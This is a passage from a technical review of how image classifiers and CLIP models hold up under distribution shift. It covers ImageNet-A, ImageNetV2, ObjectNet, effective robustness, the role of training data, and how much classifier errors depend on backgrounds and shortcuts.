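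Chat models can also give an answer that isn't on the list, as LLaVA-OneVision did for 27% of the pictures. The team scored such answers as wrong, then tried replacing each one with the listed class closest in meaning. In a third version, the models named the object without a list, and the team again matched each answer to the closest class.

| Model (original labels) | Strict list | Closest listed class | No list |
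|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |

InternVL3.5 leads LLaVA-OneVision by 21 points when the models must answer from a strict list of class names, but trails it by 3 without one. The answer format doesn't affect a CLIP-style encoder this way, because it can only choose among the names it receives. Anyone who compares encoders with chat models on ImageNet-A, or tests people on it, would need to settle the format first. Shankar and colleagues let their human participants search the list of classes and browse it as a tree, since nobody can remember all 1,000 names.

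### What a well-made test should report

The most useful addition would be a control group, because a single score mixes the effect of the new image source with the effect of selection. Builders could draw a random sample from the same candidates and put it through the same human checks, but not the filter. For ImageNet-A, this might have meant a few dozen clear dragonflies chosen at random from the 81,413. A model's drop in score from ordinary ImageNet pictures to the control would measure the effect of the new source, and its further drop on the filtered set would measure the effect of selection.

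Builders should also name the filter model and leave it out of the ranking, along with any model fine-tuned from the same network. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of other models and not using the filter model to measure how hard the test is. A margin of error beside each score lets readers see which differences are too small to matter.

The human score should come from people who had no part in choosing the examples and who answer in the same format as the models. It should include the spread between individuals as well as the majority vote. Builders can publish every annotator's label alongside the final one, so that others can rescore the models on only the undisputed examples, which would be about two thirds of the pairs in round 3 of Adversarial NLI. If a model does much better on those than on the rest, disputed labels may account for part of its shortfall. For a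 similar reason, Shankar and colleagues suggest reporting dogs, other animals and objects separately. Their best participant scored above 99% on ImageNet's object classes, so labelling errors can explain very little of a model's shortfall there.

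## Is the drop larger than ordinary accuracy predicts, and does training data explain it?

On test sets whose images were chosen without using a model, classifiers trained on ImageNet lose almost exactly as much accuracy as their ordinary scores predict. CLIP and similar models lose less, and their training data explains most of the difference. CLIP does well on drawings and paintings largely because its training data included many of them. It is less clear what in the data helps with unusual photographs like those in ImageNet-A.

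### Two test sets that no model filtered

ImageNet-A both takes its photographs from new sources and selects them using a model's errors. ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet also use new photographs but no filter model, so they make a useful comparison. For ObjectNet, crowdworkers photographed objects against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints. Taori and colleagues note that a later check found problems with some of ObjectNet's labels, but models still lost a lot of accuracy after accounting for these problems.

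People chose the pictures in ImageNetV2, and their choices had a large effect. Recht and colleagues showed crowdworkers grids of 48 candidate pictures and asked which belonged to a given class. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it, out of at least ten who judged it. The researchers made three test sets from the same candidates and removed wrongly labelled pictures from each by hand.

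| How the builders chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| To match ImageNet's own selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often picked in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Researchers usually mean the first version when they refer to ImageNetV2. Accuracy differs by 14 points between the first and last versions, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and networks tuned to match it. Pictures that workers hesitate over are evidently harder for models too.

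Selection frequency doesn't explain the whole drop. Models still lost 11.8 points on the matched version, even though its average selection frequency is slightly higher than the 0.71 of ImageNet's own pictures. Part of the remaining drop may come from measurement noise. Ten votes give only a rough estimate, so some pictures that scored well by luck were probably less clear than they seemed.

### The accuracy line

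The models lost accuracy on ImageNetV2 but kept nearly the same order. Recht and colleagues could predict a model's new accuracy from its old one with a simple formula, in percentage points:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2.$$

This formula can't hold everywhere. It predicts a negative accuracy for any model below about 18%, and only 90.8% for a perfect one. Researchers therefore usually fit the line on a logit scale, which replaces an accuracy $p$ with the logarithm of its odds:

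$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The scale converts an accuracy of 50% to 0 and spreads accuracies near 0% and 100% out towards minus and plus infinity. On this scale, according to Taori and colleagues, ordinary accuracy accounts for practically all the variation between standard models on ImageNetV2 and about 95% of it on ObjectNet.

The pattern extends beyond ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and found similar lines for satellite images, wildlife photographs from new cameras and several versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by comparing it with stored examples, fell on the same line as modern networks. Using larger models, training for longer or adding more training pictures from the same source moved results along the line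 but not above it.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose that every picture has a difficulty $\tau$, that every classifier has a skill $s$, and that the chance of a correct answer is $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the classifier's accuracy is

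$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right).$$

For two test sets with different means and variances, it follows that

$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_2) = u\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha_1) + v, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+1}{\sigma_2^2+1}}, \qquad v = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+1}}.$$

The slope $u$ and offset $v$ depend only on the test sets, so every classifier lies on the same line. $\Phi^{-1}$ stretches the scale in much the same way as the logit. Recht and colleagues don't present this as the true explanation, but it makes explicit the key assumption that the same pictures are hard for all classifiers. A model trained on very different pictures might do badly on different ones, and could then lie off the line.

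Some shifts don't produce a line. Miller and colleagues trained models to spot tumours in tissue images and tested them on images from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relation, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse after the shift. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the points can form a crescent when the training data contains a misleading correlation.

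### Effective robustness

A model that scores higher on ObjectNet may simply be better at recognising objects everywhere. To separate this from a special ability to cope with the shift, Taori and colleagues fit a line to standard models and measure how far a new model lies above it. If $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for an ordinary accuracy of $x$, then

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x) = w\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + b,$$

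where $w$ is the slope and $b$ the offset. A model $f$ has the effective robustness

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

In an invented example, the line has a slope of 1 and an offset of −0.7, and a model has an ordinary accuracy of 76%. The logit of 0.76 is 1.15. Subtracting 0.7 leaves 0.45, which corresponds to a predicted accuracy of 61.1% on the shifted test. If the model scores 70% on that test, its effective robustness is 8.9 percentage points.

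With a slope of 1, the shift multiplies every model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor, here about one half. The line therefore predicts a drop of 14.9 points for the model with 76% ordinary accuracy, but only 8.3 points, to 81.7%, for a model with 90%. Because a more accurate model should drop less anyway, a smaller drop doesn't by itself show that a model handles the shift better.

High effective robustness alone does not make a model useful. A training method can raise it by lowering ordinary accuracy more than shifted accuracy. This often happened with networks trained to resist pixel attacks. Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether a method raises accuracy on the shifted test itself.

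### Why ImageNet-A doesn't fit one line

On ImageNet-A, models with lower ordinary accuracy than a ResNet-50 score close to chance. Above that level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy comes with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A.

Under the difficulty model, the filtering may explain this. A normal sample contains easy, medium and hard pictures, so even a weak classifier gets some of them right. The filter removed every picture that its networks could classify, so most of the remaining pictures were too hard for classifiers of equal or lesser skill. A somewhat better classifier can then get many more of them right.

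Because of the bend, a large gain on ImageNet-A is weak evidence of special robustness. Taori and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on the same 200 classes, where good models already made few mistakes. An improvement there from 96% to 97% is larger than it looks because it removes a quarter of the remaining errors. They conclude that filtering doesn't necessarily produce a harder shift. The gap on ImageNet-A was huge at first but closed quickly, while the smaller gap on ImageNetV2 closed slowly.

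Because of this bend, a single line doesn't fit ImageNet-A, so researchers who study the causes of effective robustness often omit it. Many of their conclusions rest instead on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and collections of drawings.

### What lifted models above the line

Taori and colleagues tested 86 models whose developers had tried to make them more robust, for instance by altering the training images or attacking the model during training. These methods gave little or no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and similar tests. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the clearest exceptions were trained on far more data than standard ImageNet contains.

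Even these gains were small. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures gained 1.5. Another, trained on 300 million pictures from a private Google collection, gained 1.1 points, which cut its drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5. A different network trained on the same Google pictures scored 0.23 points below the accuracy predicted for it, so training on a large collection did not guarantee a gain.

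Taori and colleagues thought in 2020 that closing the gap would probably take new algorithms. CLIP appeared the next year and lost about 6 points on ImageNetV2, where most ImageNet models lost about 12. It used both a new training method and a new collection of 400 million pictures, and either could have caused the smaller drop.

### Testing five explanations of CLIP's robustness

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five possible causes: the number of training pictures, their source, captions in training, text prompts in testing, and the contrastive loss, which rewards the model for telling matching picture-caption pairs from mismatched ones.

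To compare the effects of captions and class labels on the same pictures, the researchers traced 463,622 ImageNet pictures back to Flickr and recovered the titles, descriptions and tags that the photographers had written. About 94% of these texts contained the name of the picture's class. The researchers trained one set of networks on the captions, as CLIP does, and another on the labels. Both sets had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting with CLIP's own trained text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

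These networks were weak, however. The best one trained on the Flickr captions scored 31.5% on ImageNet and 3.0% on ImageNet-A. Scores this low provide almost no evidence about whether captions help with ImageNet-A in particular.

Fang and colleagues ran a complementary experiment that kept the more varied pictures but removed most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr pictures on which CLIP training produces effective robustness. They first trained a network on the pictures alone, by matching differently altered copies of the same picture. They then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 11% of pictures whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name.

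| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average of shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all the captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then labels from simple word matching | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both networks kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted tests, so the captions made hardly any difference to robustness.

The prompts and the loss function also mattered little. Fang and colleagues tried over a hundred combinations of prompts and class names. Some raised effective robustness, but they also lowered accuracy, and the gain was only what mixing the model's answers with random guesses would have produced. Several networks trained on ImageNet with contrastive losses stayed close to the ordinary line.

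To rule out the number of pictures as the main cause, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier findings that training on a random part of a dataset lowers a model's accuracy but leaves it on the same line. Those datasets were far smaller than CLIP's, so they were extrapolating, though later experiments with up to 57 million pictures support the extrapolation. They concluded that the main cause was the source of the pictures. If so, captions help indirectly, by letting developers train on varied web pictures without paying people to label them.

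Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, found the same pattern across five network architectures and six web image datasets. CLIP models trained on any of the six datasets were robust relative to ImageNet, while those trained on the captioned ImageNet images typically lost more than half their accuracy on the shifted tests. Further training on ImageNet reduced the web-trained models' robustness but seldom removed it.

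They also found that most of the robust networks, but none of the non-robust ones, produced image embeddings in which a few components were far larger than the rest. This could help identify robust models whose training data is secret, but it doesn't show that the large components cause the robustness.

### Mixing sources dilutes the benefit

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested whether adding another source of pictures makes CLIP more robust, as it should if variety itself were the cause. The researchers trained CLIP models on each of six sources, including Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia and the stock-photo site Shutterstock, and measured effective robustness relative to ImageNet.

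No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches and Reddit on ObjectNet, while all six sources produced the same line on ImageNetV2. Models trained on equal parts of YFCC and LAION, a large collection of web pictures, fell between those trained on either source alone. This was true whether the mix contained 15 million pictures or all 30 million, so leaving out half of each source did not cause the result. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's position to the other's.

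Training on a mixture of two sources made models less robust than training on the better source alone, even though the mixture was more varied than either source. Greater diversity therefore doesn't by itself explain what helps. The results fit better with the idea that a source helps on a particular test if it contains many pictures like those in the test, and that unrelated pictures dilute the benefit. The mixture could be the better choice for a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect, because it avoids the worst result on each test.

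### CLIP's advantage depends on the ordinary test

Effective robustness compares a model's accuracy on a shifted test with its accuracy on an ordinary one, and researchers had nearly always used ImageNet as the ordinary test. ImageNet is itself a shifted test for a CLIP model trained on other pictures. On the invented line above, a model that scores 60% on ImageNet should score 42.7% on the shifted test. If it scores 55%, it seems to have 12.3 points of effective robustness. But it may have scored only 60% on ImageNet because the pictures are unfamiliar, and in that case the 42.7% prediction is too low.

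*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on YFCC, and showed that which group looks more robust can depend on the test set used to measure ordinary accuracy. The CLIP models mostly looked more robust on ImageNetV2 when that test set was ImageNet, but the ImageNet classifiers mostly did when it came from YFCC.

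They therefore predicted shifted accuracy from two ordinary tests at once, one for each source of training data:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\beta(x,y) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b.$$

Here $x$ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ is its accuracy on held-out pictures from the other source. The table shows the average effective robustness, in points, of 14 CLIP models trained on LAION.

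| Shifted test | With ImageNet as the only ordinary test | With ImageNet and LAION |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| ObjectNet | +4.2 | +1.8 |
| Artworks and other renditions | +9.5 | −0.7 |
| Sketches | +8.7 | −1.1 |
| Average | +6.0 | 0.0 |

On the renditions, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation between models, and the two accuracies together explained 98%. A formula with two inputs always fits its own data at least as well as a formula with one, so a better fit alone proves little, but this improvement is large. The formula also worked fairly well for models that Shi and colleagues had not used to fit it. The average advantage of larger downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, although they kept an advantage of 7.5 points on the renditions.

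This mostly refines Fang and colleagues' account. Both studies find that a model's results depend on which pictures it learned from. They differ on whether to call the result robustness. Under either measure, a web-trained CLIP is the better choice for classifying sketches, but the near-zero average suggests that CLIP does not cope better with things it has never seen.

Shi and colleagues labelled the pictures in the second ordinary test by searching the captions for class names, so some labels are probably wrong. The method also requires access to the training data, which companies rarely publish for their best models. Crabbé and colleagues accept that CLIP's advantage disappears with a second ordinary test, but they keep ImageNet as their reference to explain the difference it reveals.

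### Training CLIP without drawings

A more direct test is to remove one kind of picture from the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) did this for renditions, meaning drawings, paintings, clip art and other pictures with flat or simplified textures. They labelled thousands of web pictures by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and applied these to about 200 million LAION pictures. They set the classifiers to discard doubtful cases to keep the two groups clean, which left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions.

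They then trained CLIP models from scratch on different sets of 57 million pictures. The photograph column in the table averages five tests, including ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, and the rendition column averages seven.

| Training pictures | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |
| Photographs only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |

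Accuracy on renditions was nearly half lower when the training data contained no renditions than when it was a random sample of the same size. The loss was about the same with 4 million training pictures as with 57 million. So CLIP's strong results on artworks and sketches came largely from training on similar images.

The models lost almost no accuracy on photographs, and their effective robustness on ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and ImageNetV2 stayed the same. CLIP evidently can handle unusual photographs without training on drawings. It doesn't seem to need near-copies of the test pictures either. In an earlier study, several of the same researchers removed LAION pictures that closely resembled those in ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and other tests, and CLIP still generalised well.

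Training data may still explain the robustness on photographs if it covers the same kinds of unusual conditions. The 57 million web photographs probably include many animals half under water and many objects lying at odd angles that are not close copies of any test picture. Neither experiment removed these. A decisive test would train a model without photographs that are unusual in viewpoint, background or how much of the object is hidden. This would be harder than removing drawings, because it is much easier to tell a sketch from a photograph than to decide what counts as an unusual view.

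### Language models and robots

The evidence on language is more mixed. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, trained models on one dataset and tested them on others for the same task, then compared models with equal ordinary accuracy. Larger versions of BERT had higher average effective robustness in judging the sentiment of reviews, but not in natural language inference or question answering. Pretraining RoBERTa on more web text, from 10 million up to a billion tokens, helped with inference and sentiment but not question answering.

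The gains from more web text don't match the finding in vision that extra data from the same source leaves a model on the same trend line. Text and images may differ in this respect, or a billion tokens may be too few for the pattern to stabilize. The averages also include reversals. When models trained to classify sentiment in single sentences were tested on long film reviews, the larger ones had lower effective robustness. They were better at the sentences but no better at the reviews, probably because no model had learned to handle such long inputs.

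All the BERT and RoBERTa models in this study are tiny by current standards. The one large model, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 tested without examples, scored on or below the line for a small BERT trained with prompts. GPT-3 was apparently no more robust than models trained on a particular dataset, even though it had skipped that training.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied language models that generate text, using more than 6,000 saved stages of training. Instead of accuracy they compared losses, which measure how little probability a model gives to the correct text. The loss $L_y$ on one dataset followed the loss $L_x$ on another along a curve of the form

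$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y,$$

where $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses the model could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ set the shape of the curve. The researchers then changed one feature of the training at a time. New training text shifted the curve substantially. Model size had little or no effect on it, and even replacing the usual transformer with a very different design barely moved it.

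This agrees closely with the results on images. The study's nine tests included HellaSwag and WinoGrande, whose builders used adversarial filtering, but most of the others were ordinary, and the study averaged its results over all nine. It also had no matched pairs of ordinary and shifted data. The study shows that training text largely determines how progress on one kind of text carries over to another, but not whether a model does worse on filtered questions than its ordinary accuracy predicts.

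Ordinary scores are also a poor guide in a more recent test of robots. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions. Their success rates on the standard tasks ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%, and all of them did much worse under changed conditions. FastWAM beat π0.5 on the standard tasks, 97.8% to 93.3%, but did worse when conditions changed during a task, 70.1% to 73.8%. One reversal doesn't rule out a general trend, but it shows that two strong models can deviate from any such trend by quite different amounts.

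### Natural shifts and attacks

One view of these results is that natural shifts and pixel attacks are separate problems. More varied training data raises a model's accuracy on natural photographs above what its ordinary accuracy predicts, but it helps little against attacks, where the models trained on attacks do best. On this view, larger models and datasets will keep improving results on unusual photographs but will leave models almost as vulnerable to attacks.

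Taori and colleagues compared the effective robustness of non-standard models on ImageNetV2 with how well the same models resisted artificial changes. The correlation was 0.24 for noise, blur and similar corruptions, and −0.05 for pixel attacks, which supports treating robustness to natural shifts and robustness to artificial changes as separate properties.

ImageNet-A is a natural shift because its photographs are unaltered and accuracy on it rose with ordinary accuracy once models had passed the bend in the curve. Adversarial SQuAD and Adversarial NLI are harder to classify because an attacker can search for new wording whenever the model improves.

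### What the data account predicts for larger models

If training data determines the line and size moves a model along it, larger models should keep improving on shifted tests as long as their ordinary accuracy rises. They can reach a high score without any effective robustness. On the invented line above, a model needs an ordinary accuracy of 94.8% to score 90% after the shift. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose especially fast, as expected from the steep slope above the bend.

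Developers would need training data that more closely resembles the shifted test to do better than the line. Size alone should therefore help least where the training data contains few relevant examples, as with CLIP models trained without any drawings.

Training data alone doesn't explain one result on ImageNet-A. A straight line on logit axes through the scores of the two plain CLIP networks that Bolya and colleagues trained predicts about 77% on ImageNet-A for a network with 81.3% on ImageNet. With the improved training recipe and the same pictures, the larger network reached 81.3% on ImageNet and 82.8% on ImageNet-A, about six points above the line. The exact size of this gap means little, because the line is based on only two networks and the team tuned the recipe partly on ImageNet-A. Still, the result suggests that training technique can add robustness without new pictures.

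Missing data also doesn't fully explain the failures on altered objects. Photographs of five-legged dogs are extremely rare, and models do badly on them, as the data explanation predicts. But Vo and colleagues found that the models' image encoders had usually captured the extra leg, so the failure came at a later stage.

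## Do models fail because they rely on shortcuts, and does scale remove them?

Shortcuts cause some of these failures, but probably only a minority of those on ImageNet-A. Cropping the photographs to the object removed 18% to 31% of the errors of several classifiers trained on ImageNet, and part of that gain came from enlarging small objects. Larger CLIP models lose less accuracy than smaller ones when an animal appears in unusual surroundings. This seems to be mostly because they make fewer mistakes everywhere, since unusual surroundings still nearly double their error rate.

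### Why training might favour a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve this task by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position, and nothing in the training pictures favoured shape. It learned position, and did no better than guessing once the shapes moved to the other corners.

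A network can also learn to recognize cows by the grass they usually appear on. The usual training penalty discourages further learning once the network has found a simple cue that works, and grass may be enough. A larger network trained with the same penalty may only get better at detecting grass. Geirhos and colleagues also argue that collecting more data rarely removes such cues, since a larger collection of cow photographs will still mostly show grass.

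A classifier might mislabel a cow on a beach because its training data lacked cows like this one, or because it recognises the cow but gives too much weight to the sand. Changing only the surroundings can help distinguish these explanations. If the classifier is relying too much on the sand, removing the beach should correct the answer, and the wrong answers should tend to be things found on beaches. Removing the beach should not help if the cow itself is unfamiliar.

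A model could score low on ImageNet-A whether or not it relies on shortcuts, but many researchers have read the dataset as evidence that models do. Geirhos and colleagues list it among the tests that can reveal shortcuts, and *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites natural adversarial examples as a sign that networks may classify by background or texture.

### Cropping the photographs in ImageNet-A

In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) removed the surroundings from ImageNet-A photographs. Ten volunteers drew a box around the object in each photograph, and the researchers gave classifiers only the contents of the box. The volunteers discarded 127 of the 7,500 photographs because they showed several kinds of object or because the volunteers couldn't find the labelled object, as in an "ambulance" picture with no ambulance.

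| Classifier trained on ImageNet | Whole photograph | Cropped to the object | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% | 31% |
| SE-ResNeXt-101 | 14.2% | 38.0% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% | 18% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% | 27% |

ResNet-50's gain is the least informative, because the dataset keeps only pictures that this model got wrong. Its accuracy therefore starts at zero, and almost any change to the pictures would have let it get a few right. The other networks were not used to select the pictures, and they gained about as much.

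Cropping also enlarges the object, because the network resizes its input to a fixed width. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues gave ResNet-50 the cropped objects at roughly their original size in pixels. It scored 16.9%, so about two thirds of its gain came without enlargement. Enlargement mattered more for small objects. On 868 photographs in which the object's longer side was only about 14 to 28 pixels, ResNet-50 scored 7.6% with the crop alone and 27.5% when the input size was also doubled. Neither change helped much with the 2,140 photographs in which the object already spanned more than half the picture. ResNet-50 got 11.9% of those right after cropping and 13.8% at double size, so their difficulty presumably lies in the object itself, such as its pose or a hidden part.

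Heatmaps suggested a larger role for the background than cropping did. Li and colleagues examined 100 photographs and found that in about 70% of ResNeXt-50's mistakes, the region that led to the wrong answer did not overlap the object. The network labelled one stingray a "volcano" because of its surroundings. But cropping removed only 26% of its errors, so the network was often using the wrong part of the picture and could not have recognised the object anyway.

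Even the 26% may not all be due to shortcuts. Cropping removes a misleading background, but it also removes other objects that the network might reasonably have named, and it makes the labeled object fill the frame. Li and colleagues tested an object detector, which proposes regions and classifies each one without human help. With ResNeXt-101 inside it, the detector scored 22.3%, compared with 7.4% for the plain classifier at the same resolution. This gain is equally consistent with a network that relies on shortcuts and with one that has never learned to find the object.

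The researchers also made a set of 3,286 photographs with a normal amount of background, leaving out very small objects and anything that ResNet-50 could recognise once cropped. Two trained people scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600, and the best classifier scored 49.6% on the full set. After the researchers corrected the framing, the classifier still scored about 27 points below the lower-scoring person.

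### Zooming, and the pictures that no zoom rescues

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) varied the framing of each picture without marking the objects. They made 324 views of every picture, at 36 scales and nine positions, and counted a success if a network classified any of them correctly. By this measure, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 0.2% to 66.7% for ResNet-50 and from 71.3% to 98.5% for a large CLIP model.

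These are ceilings, since only someone who knows the answer can pick the right view. They are also inflated by luck. With 200 labels, a model that guessed at random on all 324 views would be right at least once with probability

$$1-\left(\tfrac{199}{200}\right)^{324} \approx 0.80,$$

which is higher than ResNet-50's score. The same calculation for 36 views gives 17%. ResNet-50 reached 55.7% with 36 views, which is well above chance, although the researchers had picked those views for being the most useful.

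A single fixed view is a fairer test. When Taesiri and colleagues enlarged every ImageNet-A picture and kept only the centre, ResNet-50's accuracy rose to 14.6%. A small vision transformer's accuracy rose from 9.6% to 24.7%, which removed about 17% of its errors. The zoom helps because the objects in ImageNet-A tend to be near the middle, so some of the progress on the dataset may reflect networks that attend more to the centre. CLIP gained nothing from the fixed zoom. Taesiri and colleagues suggest that it needs some background to recognise an object, in which case background would help CLIP more often than mislead it.

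Networks don't easily find the right view of a picture on their own. One technique adjusts the network on each test picture so that its predictions for 16 random zooms agree more confidently. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0% to 1.3% for a plain ResNet-50, and from 8.0% to 13.6% for a version trained with stronger augmentation.

Taesiri and colleagues then went through ImageNet-A and six other collections and kept the pictures that CLIP got wrong in all 324 views. People removed pictures that were impossible to classify and disputed labels, leaving the 10,980 pictures that make up ImageNet-Hard. A misleading background is probably not the main cause of CLIP's errors here, since many of the views would have cut most of it away. A lack of fine detail may not be the problem either, because sharpening the pictures with an image generator slightly lowered accuracy, though a generator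 can only invent detail that the camera missed.

Like any filtered set, ImageNet-Hard is a poor basis for comparing models. CLIP itself scores 1.9%, below the 7.3% of AlexNet from 2012, and all 68 related models that Taesiri and colleagues tested score under 16%. The best result, 39.0%, came from an EfficientNet that takes images 800 pixels wide but is also much larger than the other networks. The team estimates that 14.7% of the labels are still wrong.

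### Animals in usual and unusual places

*A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces CounterAnimal, a dataset that tests whether CLIP depends on the background. The researchers downloaded 300 to 800 recent iNaturalist photographs for each of many animals, removed unclear ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They ran a small CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate form the easy group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate form the hard group. The dataset has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 animals. The small CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against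 the sky and 41.8% in trees.

That model's drop of 30.2 points overstates the effect because the groups are based on its errors. The table omits that model and shows larger CLIP models, all trained on the same two billion captioned pictures. The last column shows the error rate in the hard group divided by the error rate in the easy group.

| CLIP image network | Easy group | Hard group | Drop | Ratio of error rates |
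|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 2.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to the background, and the absolute drop in accuracy does nearly halve. But that drop tends to shrink as overall accuracy rises, and relative to the network's other errors, the background causes at least as many extra errors in the largest network as in the smallest. Comparing the odds of a correct answer is fairer still, because a ratio of errors can't grow much when errors are already common. The easy background multiplies those odds by 2.4 for the smallest network and 2.1 for the largest, with no steady decline in between. On this evidence, scale reduces the accuracy lost to the background cue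 but does little to remove the models' reliance on it. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) separately found that every CLIP model kept a gap of more than five points.

The choice of training data mattered about as much as size. A ViT-L/14 trained on two billion loosely filtered images dropped by 16.0 points, while one trained on a smaller but more carefully filtered collection dropped by 9.4, less than the largest network in the table. The second ViT-L/14 was also more accurate in the easy group, so its advantage in odds is modest (2.1 against 2.4).

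Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost less accuracy between the groups than CLIP did. Wang and colleagues chose these backgrounds for their effect on CLIP, so the smaller loss doesn't mean that ImageNet classifiers rely less on backgrounds in general. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, against ImageNet classifiers.

### How many of CLIP's errors come from the background?

The easy and hard groups contain different photographs, so the animals may differ as well as the surroundings. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) argues that this accounts for most of the gap. They grouped the parts of each picture that CLIP represents similarly into regions, blocked one region at a time, and measured how much the picture's match with CLIP's chosen label fell. They counted a mistake as driven by the background if the important regions overlapped mainly with it.

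By this method, the background caused only 6% of CLIP's mistakes in the easy group and 7% in the hard group, even though CLIP made far more mistakes there. In about 60% of all the mistakes, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. Agarwal and colleagues point out that flamingos, for example, have different poses in the two groups.

The method probably undercounts the background's influence. The background can contribute only a little of the evidence and still change which of two similar birds a model picks. The method would attribute such a mistake to the bird, because most of the evidence came from there.

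Their second experiment supports a larger role for the background. They took 50 ImageNet pictures from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 new settings, such as beaches and kitchens. CLIP's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points, with drops of more than 50 points for some classes and almost none for others. Poor editing is unlikely to explain these drops, since people rated the edits 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object, according to Agarwal's 2026 supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*. But a locomotive in a kitchen is unlike anything in the training data, so the edits may have tested unfamiliar combinations as much as misleading cues.

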